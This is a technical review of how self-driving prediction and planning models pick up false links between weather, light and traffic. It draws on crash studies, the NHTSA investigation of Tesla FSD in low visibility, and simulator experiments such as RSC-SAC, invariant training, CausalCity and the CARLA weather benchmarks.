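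One way to fill such gaps is to have a fleet of ordinary cars collect examples from rare conditions. In *A Fleet Learning Architecture for Enhanced Behavior Predictions during Challenging External Conditions*, Wirthmüller, Klimke and colleagues (2020) propose that each car store its predictions and compare them a few seconds later with what happened. If the error exceeds a threshold, the car sends the example to a central database, together with external conditions such as the weather and the speed limit. They tested the data collection in one vehicle during a little over an hour of motorway driving. The vehicle predicted only its own movement and logged sideways errors above 0.2 metres. Errors were more common when it braked or when it accelerated sideways in one direction, but they did not examine the effect of weather.

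Recording only failures reduces data transmission, but the resulting database cannot be used to calculate the failure rate in rain because it leaves out the rainy scenes that the model predicted correctly. A thousand logged errors in rain might mean that the model predicts poorly in rain or that the fleet often drives in rain. Engineers could tell these apart if they also collected a small random sample of successful predictions with the same weather records.

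### Prediction error broken down by condition

Researchers usually report the error of a trajectory-prediction model as one average over a whole dataset. In *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) related the error at intersections to three groups of scene features: the motion of the target (the road user whose path the model predicts), the road users around it, and other features. They also trained several copies of the model and used the disagreement between them as a sign that a scene was unfamiliar. The target's motion had a relatively strong effect on both the error and the disagreement.

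If prediction error depends strongly on the target's motion, weather can change the score by changing speeds. For example, a model that always overestimates speed by 10% will place a car travelling at 50 km/h 6.9 metres too far ahead after five seconds. If rain slows the car to 45 km/h, the error falls to 6.3 metres. A table of errors by weather would then show smaller errors in rain, although the model still overestimates speed by the same 10%.

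Shao and colleagues also tested models on intersection datasets other than the one used for training. Some predictions failed badly, but they found that combining several copies of the model made it more robust. They name time, place, country and weather as possible causes of shifts between datasets. As with the *Shifts* test data, several of these can change at once, so their effects cannot be separated.

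Gong, Li and colleagues (2022) studied darkness by itself in *Leveraging Multi-stream Information Fusion for Trajectory Prediction in Low-illumination Scenarios* by lowering the exposure of existing video from urban intersections. Their model combines images, the apparent motion between frames, and the tracks of other vehicles. It predicted paths better than the models they compared it with, on both the original and the darkened video. Because each darkened scene contains the same cars making the same movements, a difference in error between the two versions cannot come from traffic. Re-rendering applies the same principle with more realistic changes of weather and light. Darkened daytime video, however, lacks the headlight glare and empty streets of night, and its drivers behaved as people do in daylight. If a model failed on the darkened version, it might have been unable to detect the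 cars or it might have used the darkness as a cue, and the error alone would not show which.

### Crashes by light and weather

Crash records cover driving on real roads at night and in rain. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) covers 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation and about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The crashes of vehicles with automation include 1,099 of level 4 vehicles, which are designed to drive themselves within set limits, and 1,001 of level 2 vehicles, which assist a driver who remains in charge.

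For the main analysis, Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 crashes of level 4 vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles. The matched crashes happened at the same place, or at a similar one within five miles, on the same type of road, and at a comparable time and day of the week. The researchers then estimated which circumstances distinguish the crashes of level 4 vehicles from the others. The results for light and rain are in the opposite direction to the raw shares.

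| Condition | Share of level 2 and 4 crashes | Share of human-driven crashes | Matched odds ratio, level 4 only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 3.5% | 4.9% | 5.25 (2.55 to 10.79) |
| Rain | 11% | 5% | 0.335 (0.195 to 0.577) |

The mix of vehicles explains much of the reversal for rain. Abdel-Aty and Ding report that the share of crashes that happened in rain was 13.65% higher for level 2 vehicles than for level 4 vehicles, apparently meaning percentage points. If so, about 4.5% of level 4 crashes happened in rain, close to the share for human-driven vehicles, and the excess in the raw data came from level 2 driver-assistance systems.

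The odds ratio of 5.25 compares crashes with other crashes, so it does not mean that crash risk is five times as high at dusk. In a matched group of six, if exactly one crash happened at dusk and the six were otherwise alike, the chance that it was the automated one would be 51%, compared with 17% if light made no difference. If automated cars crashed a fifth as often per mile as human-driven ones in full daylight and equally often at dusk, and both had the same pattern of mileage, the odds ratio would be 5, even though the automated cars were no more dangerous in either condition. Abdel-Aty and Ding say that a direct comparison of crash risk is not viable because the numbers of vehicles and the distances they cover are so unequal.

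They suggest that cameras and other sensors adapt too slowly to changing light, and that long shadows and reflections interfere with them. This visibility explanation is plausible, but their data cannot test it. In 252 (79%) of the 319 rear-end crashes between level 4 and human-driven vehicles, the human-driven vehicle ran into the automated one. If the dusk crashes were similar, human drivers failing to notice a braking car in poor light would explain many of them. A person was also driving the level 4 vehicle in 72% of the 67 rear-end crashes where it was the one behind. The description of the matched set does not mention removing crashes under manual control.

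The matching also creates a problem. Crashes within a group happened at about the same hour, so differences in light must come mostly from the date or from how someone filled in the form. At six in the evening, for example, it is light in June but dark in December. The two kinds of crash came from different reporting systems, which may distinguish dusk from darkness differently. Dusk crashes must also have been few, about 19 if they made up the same share of the 548 as of the full data (3.5%). The model also adjusts for injury severity, which is risky because poor light may itself make a crash more severe.

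The low ratio for rain also has several possible explanations. Abdel-Aty and Ding credit radar, which can detect objects more than 150 metres away in rain or fog. But an operator that kept its test cars off the road in heavy rain would also have few crashes in rain. Another comparison of test-vehicle crashes with those of human drivers, by Tu and colleagues, partly agrees with the finding on light. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* summarises that study as showing that automated test vehicles coped poorly with low light, complex traffic and badly aligned roads. Unlit roads are often badly aligned, so light may not be a separate cause even in that study.

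### The investigation of Tesla's software

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has examined fewer crashes in more detail. In October 2024 it opened an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

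On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD in low visibility to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarizes the first stage, lists nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. The new stage covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002, and NHTSA plans to examine six more incidents that may be related. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, this stage is often the last before a recall.

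NHTSA's main concern is how the system warns drivers. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or fog, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes it may not know of every crash, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

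Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash of November 2023 to the regulator. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company announced "direct photon-counting", a way of processing the raw camera signal that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, gives Tesla's general position that FSD requires drivers to stay attentive and intervene when necessary. On the lack of radar, Jalopnik quotes an earlier post in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that radar had begun to add more noise than information and that people, too, drive with eyes and a brain. Jalopnik objects that fog and glare have little effect on radar.

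The regulator followed up on 2 July 2026 with a long list of questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to detect a loss of visibility and warn the driver. The regulator also requested material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face daily fines, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a report by the website Electrek.

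These crashes look mainly like failures of visibility. A planner cannot brake for a car that the cameras did not detect, whatever it has learned about weather and traffic. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and according to a footnote, headlights and wipers may clear darkness and general rain. The investigation would therefore be unlikely to uncover a shortcut based on ordinary darkness or rain.

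Some of the material NHTSA has requested could still help separate the causes, including video of each crash and drawings of FSD's planned path with the surrounding road users. If the drawings show no vehicle ahead, perception failed. If they show the vehicle in the right place and a path straight through it, poor visibility is a less likely cause, provided that the planner worked from the same objects. The letter also asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow a crash rate to be calculated for FSD as a whole, but a rate for fog or glare would require the mileage driven in those conditions.

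### Why a worse result at night does not reveal a shortcut

In all these records, other conditions change along with light and weather. The wet trips in SHRP2 may have met different traffic from the dry ones, and a crash at dusk may involve low sun or a tired driver in the vehicle behind. Worse performance at night is therefore not proof of a shortcut, and a model that relies on one could still do well if the test roads are as empty after dark as those in the training data.

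Recorded driving could provide stronger evidence if researchers looked for occasions when the light changed but the traffic did not, such as the end of summer time. In Boston in early November, 5:30 p.m. shifts over one weekend from just before sunset to almost an hour after it, while most people keep their working hours. Researchers could run a planner on recordings of the same streets from the Friday before and the Monday after, keeping only scenes in which it correctly detected the surrounding vehicles. If the planner chose higher speeds after dark in equally heavy traffic, while human drivers' speeds stayed the same or fell, a shortcut would be the most likely explanation. Comparing the planner with human drivers allows for justified caution in the dark.

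Even this comparison would leave some doubt, because Friday traffic differs from Monday traffic and a detector may find a vehicle in the dark but misjudge its distance. A fleet would also need to record the same streets many times in those few days.

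## Experiments that build a false link into training data and then reverse it

Recorded driving data rarely includes a busy day and a busy night that differ only in lighting. Researchers can create such a pair in a simulator, or they can add an artificial input to recorded data. They choose two quantities that don't affect each other, such as lighting and the number of cars, and make them vary together in the training data. After training, they reverse or alter the link and measure how much worse the model performs.

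This design gives the most direct evidence of a shortcut because the experimenters created the link and know it is false. The test can also use familiar conditions in a new combination. For example, a model might be trained on heavy traffic in daylight and empty roads at night, then tested on heavy traffic at night. If it does badly, neither darkness nor heavy traffic alone can be the reason, because the training data included both.

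De Haan and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with Atari games. They printed the expert's previous action on the screen as a small white number, then trained one network to imitate the expert from the marked images and another from the original images. In Pong, the network trained with the number had the lower error on held-out recordings but scored fewer points when it played. The number works like the brake lamp in their driving example. During play, it showed the network's own last action instead of the expert's, so the experimenters did not have to reverse the link themselves. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) tests planners with a similar cue, icons on the camera image that depend on the expert's action.

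### Daylight and traffic swapped in a simulator

Ding and colleagues applied the design to daylight and traffic. Their models use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward, rather than copying an expert. The program can still learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that relies on a shortcut, because it practises only in the situations the simulator provides.

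The Brightness task runs in the driving simulator CARLA. During training, many vehicles surround the car in the daytime and none do in the evening. In the test, the roads are busy in the evening and empty in the daytime. The policy receives 24 numbers describing the situation, not a camera image, and outputs two numbers to control the car. Poor visibility therefore cannot explain a worse result in the evening.

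Ding and colleagues compared their method, RSC-SAC, with seven others. All build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The rewards below are multiples of plain SAC's reward before the swap.

| Method | What it adds to SAC | Reward before the swap | Reward after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Nothing | 1.00 ± 0.09 | 0.56 ± 0.13 |
| RMDP-G | Gaussian noise on the 24 numbers | 1.04 ± 0.09 | 0.55 ± 0.15 |
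| RMDP-U | Uniform noise on the 24 numbers | 1.02 ± 0.09 | 0.54 ± 0.19 |
| ATLA | An adversary that makes small, harmful changes to them | 0.99 ± 0.11 | 0.48 ± 0.11 |
| DBC | Features meant to stay the same across conditions | 0.75 ± 0.12 | 0.52 ± 0.18 |
| Active | Extra practice where the outcome is uncertain | 1.02 ± 0.10 | 0.47 ± 0.14 |
| MoCoDA | New examples pieced together from parts of others | 0.65 ± 0.17 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
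| RSC-SAC | Altered states and a learned causal graph | 0.92 ± 0.31 | 0.99 ± 0.11 |

Plain SAC lost 44% of its reward when the pairing changed. The methods designed to withstand noise or an adversary did no better, and the first seven results after the swap are too close, given their spreads, to rank. Noise produces situations close to those the policy already knows, but a busy evening is not close to a busy afternoon if brightness is one of the 24 numbers. RSC-SAC lost no reward on average. Its result before the swap has by far the widest spread in that column, so some runs may have done poorly under ordinary conditions despite the average of 0.92.

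Each figure is a single average over the shifted test, so it doesn't show which half of the swap lowered the reward. A policy that relied on brightness might drive too fast in evening traffic, or it might drive very slowly on an empty road at noon. Both errors would lower the reward, but only driving too fast in traffic is dangerous.

The link in training also had no exceptions. In the earlier worked example, 5% of recordings broke the link, and reweighting could make those recordings count for more. Here, nothing in the policy's training data contradicted a rule based on brightness. Real fleets record some busy nights, so ordinary training on their data may be less vulnerable than it was in this task.

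The benchmark has three other driving tasks. Plain SAC kept 0.81 of its reward when pedestrians who had crossed only on a green light began to cross on red, and 0.63 when trucks became fast and motorcycles slow. It kept only 0.13 when another driver, who had always accelerated in training, began to slow down and block the road. RSC-SAC scored between 1.02 and 1.04 in all three. The drop to 0.13 is weak evidence of a shortcut, because another driver's behaviour is a real reason to drive differently. In four tasks with a robot arm, RSC-SAC scored between 0.61 and 0.98 after the change and plain SAC between 0.08 and 0.58. RSC-SAC therefore helped in every task but did not always restore full performance.

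### A decision model with a hidden confounder

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends, with some randomness, on the present state and the action. Ding and colleagues add a hidden confounder *c*, drawn afresh at each step. The probability of each number in the next state is then an average over the confounder's possible values:

$$\Pr(s_{\text{next}}^{i}\mid s,a)=\sum_{c}P^{c}(c)\,\Pr(s_{\text{next}}^{i}\mid s,a,c)$$

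Here *s*<sup>i</sup> is one of the numbers in the state, *a* is the action, and *P*<sup>c</sup> is the distribution of the confounder. In the driving example, *c* stands for the sun and human activity, which together set the brightness and the number of vehicles. The reward depends only on the state and the action.

An ordinary policy maximises the expected total reward under the confounder's training distribution. A robust policy in this model maximises the worst expected total over all distributions within a distance σ of it:

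$$\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{P\in\,\mathcal{U}^{\sigma}(P^{c})}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, *r* the reward at each step and *T* the number of steps. Earlier robust training also optimised for the worst case, but it varied the probabilities of the next state directly, without a model of what causes them to change. Allowing enough variation to include busy evenings then also allows many situations that could never occur, which makes the policy too cautious. Varying the hidden cause instead can produce a busy evening without allowing impossible situations such as cars that jump from place to place.

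The paper's second theorem is that for σ above one half, there are tasks in which the new model's optimal policy has a worst-case total reward at least *T*/8 higher than that of the optimal policy under ordinary robust training, however much variation the ordinary training allows. The reward is at most 1 per step, so *T*/8 is an eighth of the highest possible total.

The proof constructs one such task, in which only the first action matters. In training the hidden variable is always 0, so action 0 earns a reward of 1 at every later step and action 1 earns nothing more. If the hidden variable is 1, the rewards are swapped. The policy cannot observe the hidden variable before it acts. A policy from ordinary robust training always chooses action 0, while the optimal policy of the new model chooses each action with probability 1/2.

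Suppose the task has 100 steps and the hidden variable may be 1 in up to three quarters of cases. The worst expected total is then 25.75 for the policy that always chooses action 0 and 50.5 for the coin toss. The difference of 24.75 is well above *T*/8, which is 12.5. Under the training conditions, however, the coin toss still earns 50.5, while always choosing action 0 earns 100. In this task, protecting against the worst case therefore gives up about half of the ordinary reward.

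The proof does not cover the full range stated in the theorem. The gap in the constructed task is (σ − ½)(*T* − 1), which is less than 1 for σ = 0.51 and 100 steps. The published calculation assumes that the hidden variable can be 1 with probability ¾, which requires σ to be at least ¾. A different task might prove the bound for the full range, but the published proof supports it only for large shifts. The constructed task also has no false cue, such as brightness, for the policy to follow. The coin toss is a hedge against something unobservable, so the evidence about daylight comes only from the simulator.

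### How RSC-SAC trains a policy

Nobody gives the program the confounder or the causal graph, so RSC-SAC approximates a change in the confounder by altering states that it has already met. Training repeats these steps:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the program stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. The program draws a batch of stored examples and selects a share β of them at random.
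3. In each selected state, it picks one number at random and replaces it with the same number from another example in the batch. It chooses the example that differs most in that number and least in all the others.
4. A learned model predicts the reward and the next state that would follow from the altered state, and the program substitutes these predictions for the recorded ones.
5. The program corrects the model by comparing its predictions with what happened in the simulator. A penalty on the number of arrows in the model's causal graph encourages it to drop inputs that it does not need.
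6. SAC updates the policy on the mixture of real and altered examples.

For state *s*<sub>t</sub> and position *i*, the program takes the replacement from the example *k* that maximises

$$\frac{(s_t^{i}-s_k^{i})^2}{\sum_{j\neq i}(s_t^{j}-s_k^{j})^2}$$

In the Brightness task, the program might give a busy afternoon the brightness of an evening, creating a busy evening, a combination missing from the training data. If the model's causal graph has no arrow from brightness to the reward or to the other vehicles' movements, the model predicts the same consequences as in daylight. The policy thus learns from artificial examples that brightness does not change the right manoeuvre.

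Parts of this procedure help even without the swapping. In the task with the blocking driver, the full method scored 1.02, a version without the altered states scored 0.66, a version without the causal graph scored 0.51, and plain SAC scored 0.13. Ding and colleagues also found that encouraging sparsity alone, by penalizing the weights of SAC's first layer, helped when the false cue was irrelevant to the task, as brightness is, but not when both linked quantities mattered. The method worked well with 20% to 70% of the examples altered. At 1% it gave no protection, and above 80% performance fell both before and after the swap.

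Rain would be a harder test than brightness. If a program replaces the wetness value of a dry, busy road with that of a wet, empty one, the model has to predict how cars brake in traffic on a wet road, a case missing from its training data. A graph with few arrows might omit the real effect of wetness on braking along with the false link to traffic. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that altering one number sometimes breaks a true causal relation and lowers performance. They tested the method only on short lists of numbers. In a camera image, brightness affects every pixel, so a program cannot swap it without re-rendering the scene.

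When this work appeared in 2023, Ding and colleagues knew of no benchmark for spurious correlations within the state of a reinforcement learner. Later researchers have used the general design, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the daylight and traffic swap, with or without camera images. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plants false cues in CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Four numbers describe the cart and the pole, and eight more encode the best action during training but become noise in testing. The proposed remedy is to give the policy only the first four numbers, which engineers can do only if they already know which inputs are false and can separate them.

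A policy's own habits can also create a false link, which Suau (2025) calls policy confounding in *Breaking Habits*. For example, a car that always took the bypass in the rush hour would never meet heavy traffic in the city centre and might associate the centre with empty streets. Suau shows by analysis and experiment that the advantage function reduces the problem. This function scores an action relative to the value of the state in which the policy takes it, and gives less weight to actions that the policy already favours. The advantage function would help less with a link between daylight and traffic, which exists whatever the car does.

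### A false noise reading in pedestrian data

For trajectory prediction, Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, planted a false cue in recordings of real pedestrians. They used ETH-UCY, a dataset from five places. The model receives eight positions of each person, covering 3.2 seconds, and predicts the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. To each position they added a third number, σ, presented as the amount of noise in the observation:

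$$\gamma_t=(\dot{x}_{t+8}-\dot{x}_t)^2+(\dot{y}_{t+8}-\dot{y}_t)^2,\qquad \sigma_t=\alpha\,(\gamma_t+1)$$

The dotted letters stand for the distance covered in one time step, so γ measures how much the person's velocity changes over eight steps. The idea comes from crowds, where people block the camera's view of one another and also swerve to avoid one another, so noisy observations and curved paths occur together even though the noise doesn't cause the turns.

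The factor α sets the strength of the cue. Liu and colleagues used values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at the four training places and values up to 64 at the fifth, which they kept for testing. They compared three kinds of training. Standard training minimises the average error over all examples. The counterfactual method, from Chen and colleagues' work on pedestrians, makes a second prediction from a counterfactual input. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, explains that this kind of method treats the second prediction as the bias and subtracts it from the first. Liu and colleagues' own method, invariant training, minimises

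$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\left[R^{e}+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_{g}R^{e}\rVert^{2}\right]$$

where *R*<sup>e</sup> is the error at place *e*, *g* is the part of the network that turns internal features into a path, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term is large if a small adjustment of *g* would noticeably reduce the error at one place. A cue that has a different meaning at each place calls for different adjustments, so the penalty discourages the network from using it.

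At the highest strength, the average displacement error (ADE) rose to 3.0 metres with standard training, about three times its level in the training range, and to about 2.5 metres with the counterfactual method. Invariant training was much less sensitive. *Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting* (Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with the published code and added a new method, GCRL. Its ADE figures, in metres, are as follows.

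| Training | α = 8 | α = 16 | α = 32 | α = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.80 | 2.15 | 2.64 | 2.68 |
| Counterfactual | 0.80 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 2.68 |
| Invariant, λ = 1 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 1.96 |
| Invariant, λ = 3 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Invariant, λ = 5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| GCRL | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

GCRL models the features that all places share separately from those that vary between places, and it learns to reconstruct the past path. Its error stays constant, as one would expect if it ignored the planted number. At a strength of 8, which is within the training range, GCRL and all three versions of invariant training did worse than standard training. As with reweighting, testing only under familiar conditions would favour a less robust model.

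Raising the penalty from λ = 3 to λ = 5 lowered the error at a strength of 32 but raised it at 64. Invariant training also depends on the cue's strength varying from place to place. In the Brightness task the link was the same throughout training, so the penalty would have had no variation to detect. A fleet operator would need recordings from cities or seasons in which daylight and traffic are linked to different degrees, such as a town with a busy nightlife and one where the streets empty at 8 p.m.

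The experiment stretches the scale of the cue until its values are unfamiliar, an important departure from the ideal design, which would reverse the link. A person walking at 1.3 metres per second covers 0.52 metres per step, and even a complete about-turn gives a γ of only about 1.1. The largest reading for such a walker in training is therefore about 17. At a strength of 64, someone walking in a perfectly straight line has a reading of 64. The standard model predicted that people would abruptly slow down. It was certainly using the planted number, but its error reflects both reliance on the cue and the erratic behaviour of networks outside their training range.

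The planted number also contains information that no real noise reading could. At the last observed position, γ depends on the person's velocity 3.2 seconds later, which falls in the period the model has to predict. Standard training was therefore unusually likely to produce a model that relied on γ.

Liu and colleagues also compared the three methods on the original data, with no planted number and a different place held out for the test. Errors were 0.536 ± 0.015 metres for standard training, 0.512 ± 0.057 for the counterfactual method and 0.457 ± 0.054 for invariant training. The benefit may therefore extend to natural links, although nobody knows which links, if any, the penalty removed.

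Invariant training did not help when the way people move itself changed. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues simulated walkers who kept at least 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres apart in training and 0.6 metres apart in the test. The test error was 0.192 metres with standard training and 0.191 with invariant training. It fell to 0.107 when they added a separate network that received examples of how people at each place behave. Invariant training would probably not help with the longer gaps that drivers leave on a wet road either.

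### CausalCity

*CausalCity*, described in a 2021 preprint by McDuff, Song and colleagues, is a driving simulator designed with weather in mind as a confounder. It has a few city blocks with traffic lights and cars that steer, brake and avoid collisions by themselves. Users give each car a starting point and a list of instructions such as "turn left" or "merge right". They can also set the strength of rain, fog and snow, the wetness of the road and the hour of day, and can make speed or stopping distance depend on the water on the road. An experimenter could therefore plant a false link between rain and traffic while keeping the true link between rain and braking.

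The preprint's experiments tested whether a program could work out from the cars' movements which cars were linked. They did not use these settings. In a linked pair, a leader and a follower receive the same instructions, but the leader starts further ahead. The other cars receive unrelated instructions. McDuff and colleagues made two datasets, each with 4,000 scenarios for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. In the simple one, all cars move at a constant speed and the leader stays exactly 30 pixels ahead. In the other, cars slow down and stop for traffic lights and other cars, so a follower may catch up with its leader at a red light, or fall behind if the light turns red after only the leader has passed.

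Two of the three methods tested, NRI and V-CDN, infer a graph of links before they predict the cars' paths. McDuff and colleagues scored these graphs by F1, which combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of true links found; a perfect score is 1. Scores were generally lower with traffic lights and reactive cars, particularly with eight cars. They also fell as the number of cars increased and rose as more of them were linked. The preprint gives the scores only in bar charts, with axes marked no higher than 0.60. With two links among eight cars, a program that reported a link in both directions between every pair would score about 0.07. Errors in the predicted paths, up to about 20 seconds ahead, were also larger with lights and reactive cars, and they grew fastest for the third method, NS-DR, which does not infer links.

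The leader–follower design has a weakness as a test of causal reasoning. The two cars move alike because they have the same list of instructions, although McDuff and colleagues describe the leader as causing the follower's movements. If someone stopped the leader in a side street, the follower would keep following its list and react only if the leader blocked its way. By the definition used here, the shared list is a confounder and the link between the cars is mostly a spurious correlation. A program could therefore score highly by finding cars with similar routes, even if it couldn't tell causes from correlations.

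The abstract of the version published in April 2022 (McDuff, Song and colleagues, 2022) again describes experiments with three methods and does not mention weather. *CausalCity* is suitable for studying weather as a confounder, but its reported experiments provide no evidence about it.

### Whether planted links are too crude

These experiments use artificial cues. In a real city, evening roads are never completely empty, and no sensor reports a number calculated from a pedestrian's future path. A sceptic might therefore object that the experiments only prove that a model will use an obvious false cue when an experimenter supplies one.

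Research on image and text classification gives the objection some support. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for methods meant to prevent shortcuts. The best method on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and results on the two were negatively correlated. RSC-SAC's success in one simulated task is therefore a poor guide to its performance on real recordings.

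But the disagreement does not depend only on whether a link was planted or natural. Bell and colleagues argue that the effect of a false cue depends on how often it matches the answer and how easily the model can learn the cue and the intended task. They combine these factors in one measure, *K*, which is high if a model trained on reweighted data assigns much more probability than an ordinary model to the right answers in the group where models do worst. Waterbirds, which has a planted link, has a *K* of 1.32, close to the 1.35 of CheXpert, a collection of real chest X-rays whose link arose in hospitals. NICO++ has a *K* of −0.47.

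Bell and colleagues also added noise to the Waterbirds images. Noise on the bird raised *K*, and noise on the background lowered it. This agrees with the theory that a false cue has more influence when the true cue is harder to see. It also suggests that the Brightness task could understate the danger of real darkness, because its policy receives numbers, which darkness does not degrade as it does a camera image. The task could also overstate the danger, because its perfect link is more misleading than the partial link in real traffic.

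A more realistic experiment would use camera images and a link with some exceptions. In *CausalCity*, for example, researchers could make 95% of wet roads quiet and 95% of dry roads busy, and lengthen every car's stopping distance in the wet. They would train a planner on this data, then test it on equal numbers of busy wet, quiet wet, busy dry and quiet dry roads, with the same stopping distances as in training. A planner that drove too fast on busy wet roads, even when it had detected the other cars, would probably have learned the false link between rain and traffic. A planner that drove at the same speed on wet and dry roads in equal traffic would have failed to learn that rain lengthens stopping distances.

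## Simulator tests that change one driving condition at a time

In the experiment that swapped day and night traffic, the planner had been trained on both darkness and heavy traffic, but not on the two together. A more common simulator test changes a single condition, such as the weather, to a value that was missing from the training data. This test measures how much performance drops but doesn't identify the cause, because poor visibility, unfamiliar appearance and reliance on a false cue can all contribute.

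### The "new weather" tests in CARLA

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced the CARLA simulator together with a test of this kind. They compared a modular pipeline, in which a network labels the image and hand-written rules choose the path, with an imitation learner and a reinforcement learner. They trained all three in one town, on clear days, at clear sunsets, in daytime rain and just after daytime rain. For the tests, they added a second town and two new kinds of weather, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset.

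With other cars and pedestrians present, the imitation learner reached 83% of its destinations in the training conditions, 82% in the new weather and 38% in the new town. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this difference to its training, which covered several kinds of weather but only one town. The modular pipeline did better in the two new weather conditions than in the training weather because its perception system happened to work better in them. The developers later ran the benchmark three more times and got very similar results, according to CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018).

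An episode with a collision could still count as a success, because the episode continued afterwards. In the new weather, the imitation learner hit another car every 1.9 km on average, compared with every 3.3 km in the training conditions. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stricter benchmark, NoCrash, which counts an episode as a failure if the car has a collision above a set force. The paper's planner, CILRS, is an imitation learner that also estimates the car's speed from the image. Its success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

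| Traffic | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 96 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 83 | 77 | 49 | 56 |
| Dense | 42 | 47 | 23 | 24 |

New weather changed the success rate by at most 6 points, whereas dense traffic lowered it by 55 points even in the training conditions. On empty roads in the new town, the planner did better in new weather than in familiar weather, possibly because the familiar set included heavy rain at noon, which may have been harder to handle there than either type of new weather.

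A weather shortcut was unlikely to arise in this benchmark. For each training episode, Codevilla and colleagues independently drew the weather at random from four types and the number of vehicles at random from 30 to 70. The expert was a program that drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and about 15 km/h in turns, and slowed for pedestrians and cars ahead. Its description mentions no adjustment for rain. The recordings therefore contained neither a false link between weather and traffic nor the real one between rain and speed. There was also no night driving, since CARLA at first offered only midday and sunset.

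The planner did learn a different shortcut, associating low speed with not accelerating, because a car waiting at a red light is usually still waiting a moment later. After stopping, it sometimes never set off again. With more training data, a larger share of episodes failed this way. Estimating speed from the image reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Five conditions in VISTA

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested more conditions, including night. They used VISTA, a closed-loop simulator that takes camera images recorded on real drives and adjusts them to the simulated car's position. They described each environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). They trained most planners on rural roads on dry summer days with other cars present, then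 tested them in environments that differed from the training environment in one, two or three factors.

For each configuration they ran 100 episodes in the training environment and 100 in changed ones. An episode lasted at most 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or 6.7 seconds, and the planner succeeded if it reached the end without an early stop. Episodes this short can test lane keeping but not much else. In the main text the planner outputs steering and throttle, but the appendix gives only curvature (how sharply the car should turn) as the training target. If the planners learned only curvature, the results could not reveal a shortcut that made them drive too fast in the dark.

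Mallak and Maalouf measured each drop in success relative to the planner's success rate in its training conditions. If a planner succeeded in every episode under those conditions, a 31% drop would leave it with a 69% success rate.

| What changed | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Night to day | 67.4% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
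| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Autumn to spring | 84.6% |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 28.6% |
| Autumn to summer, day to night | 68.8% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81.0% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22.3% |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 82.6% |

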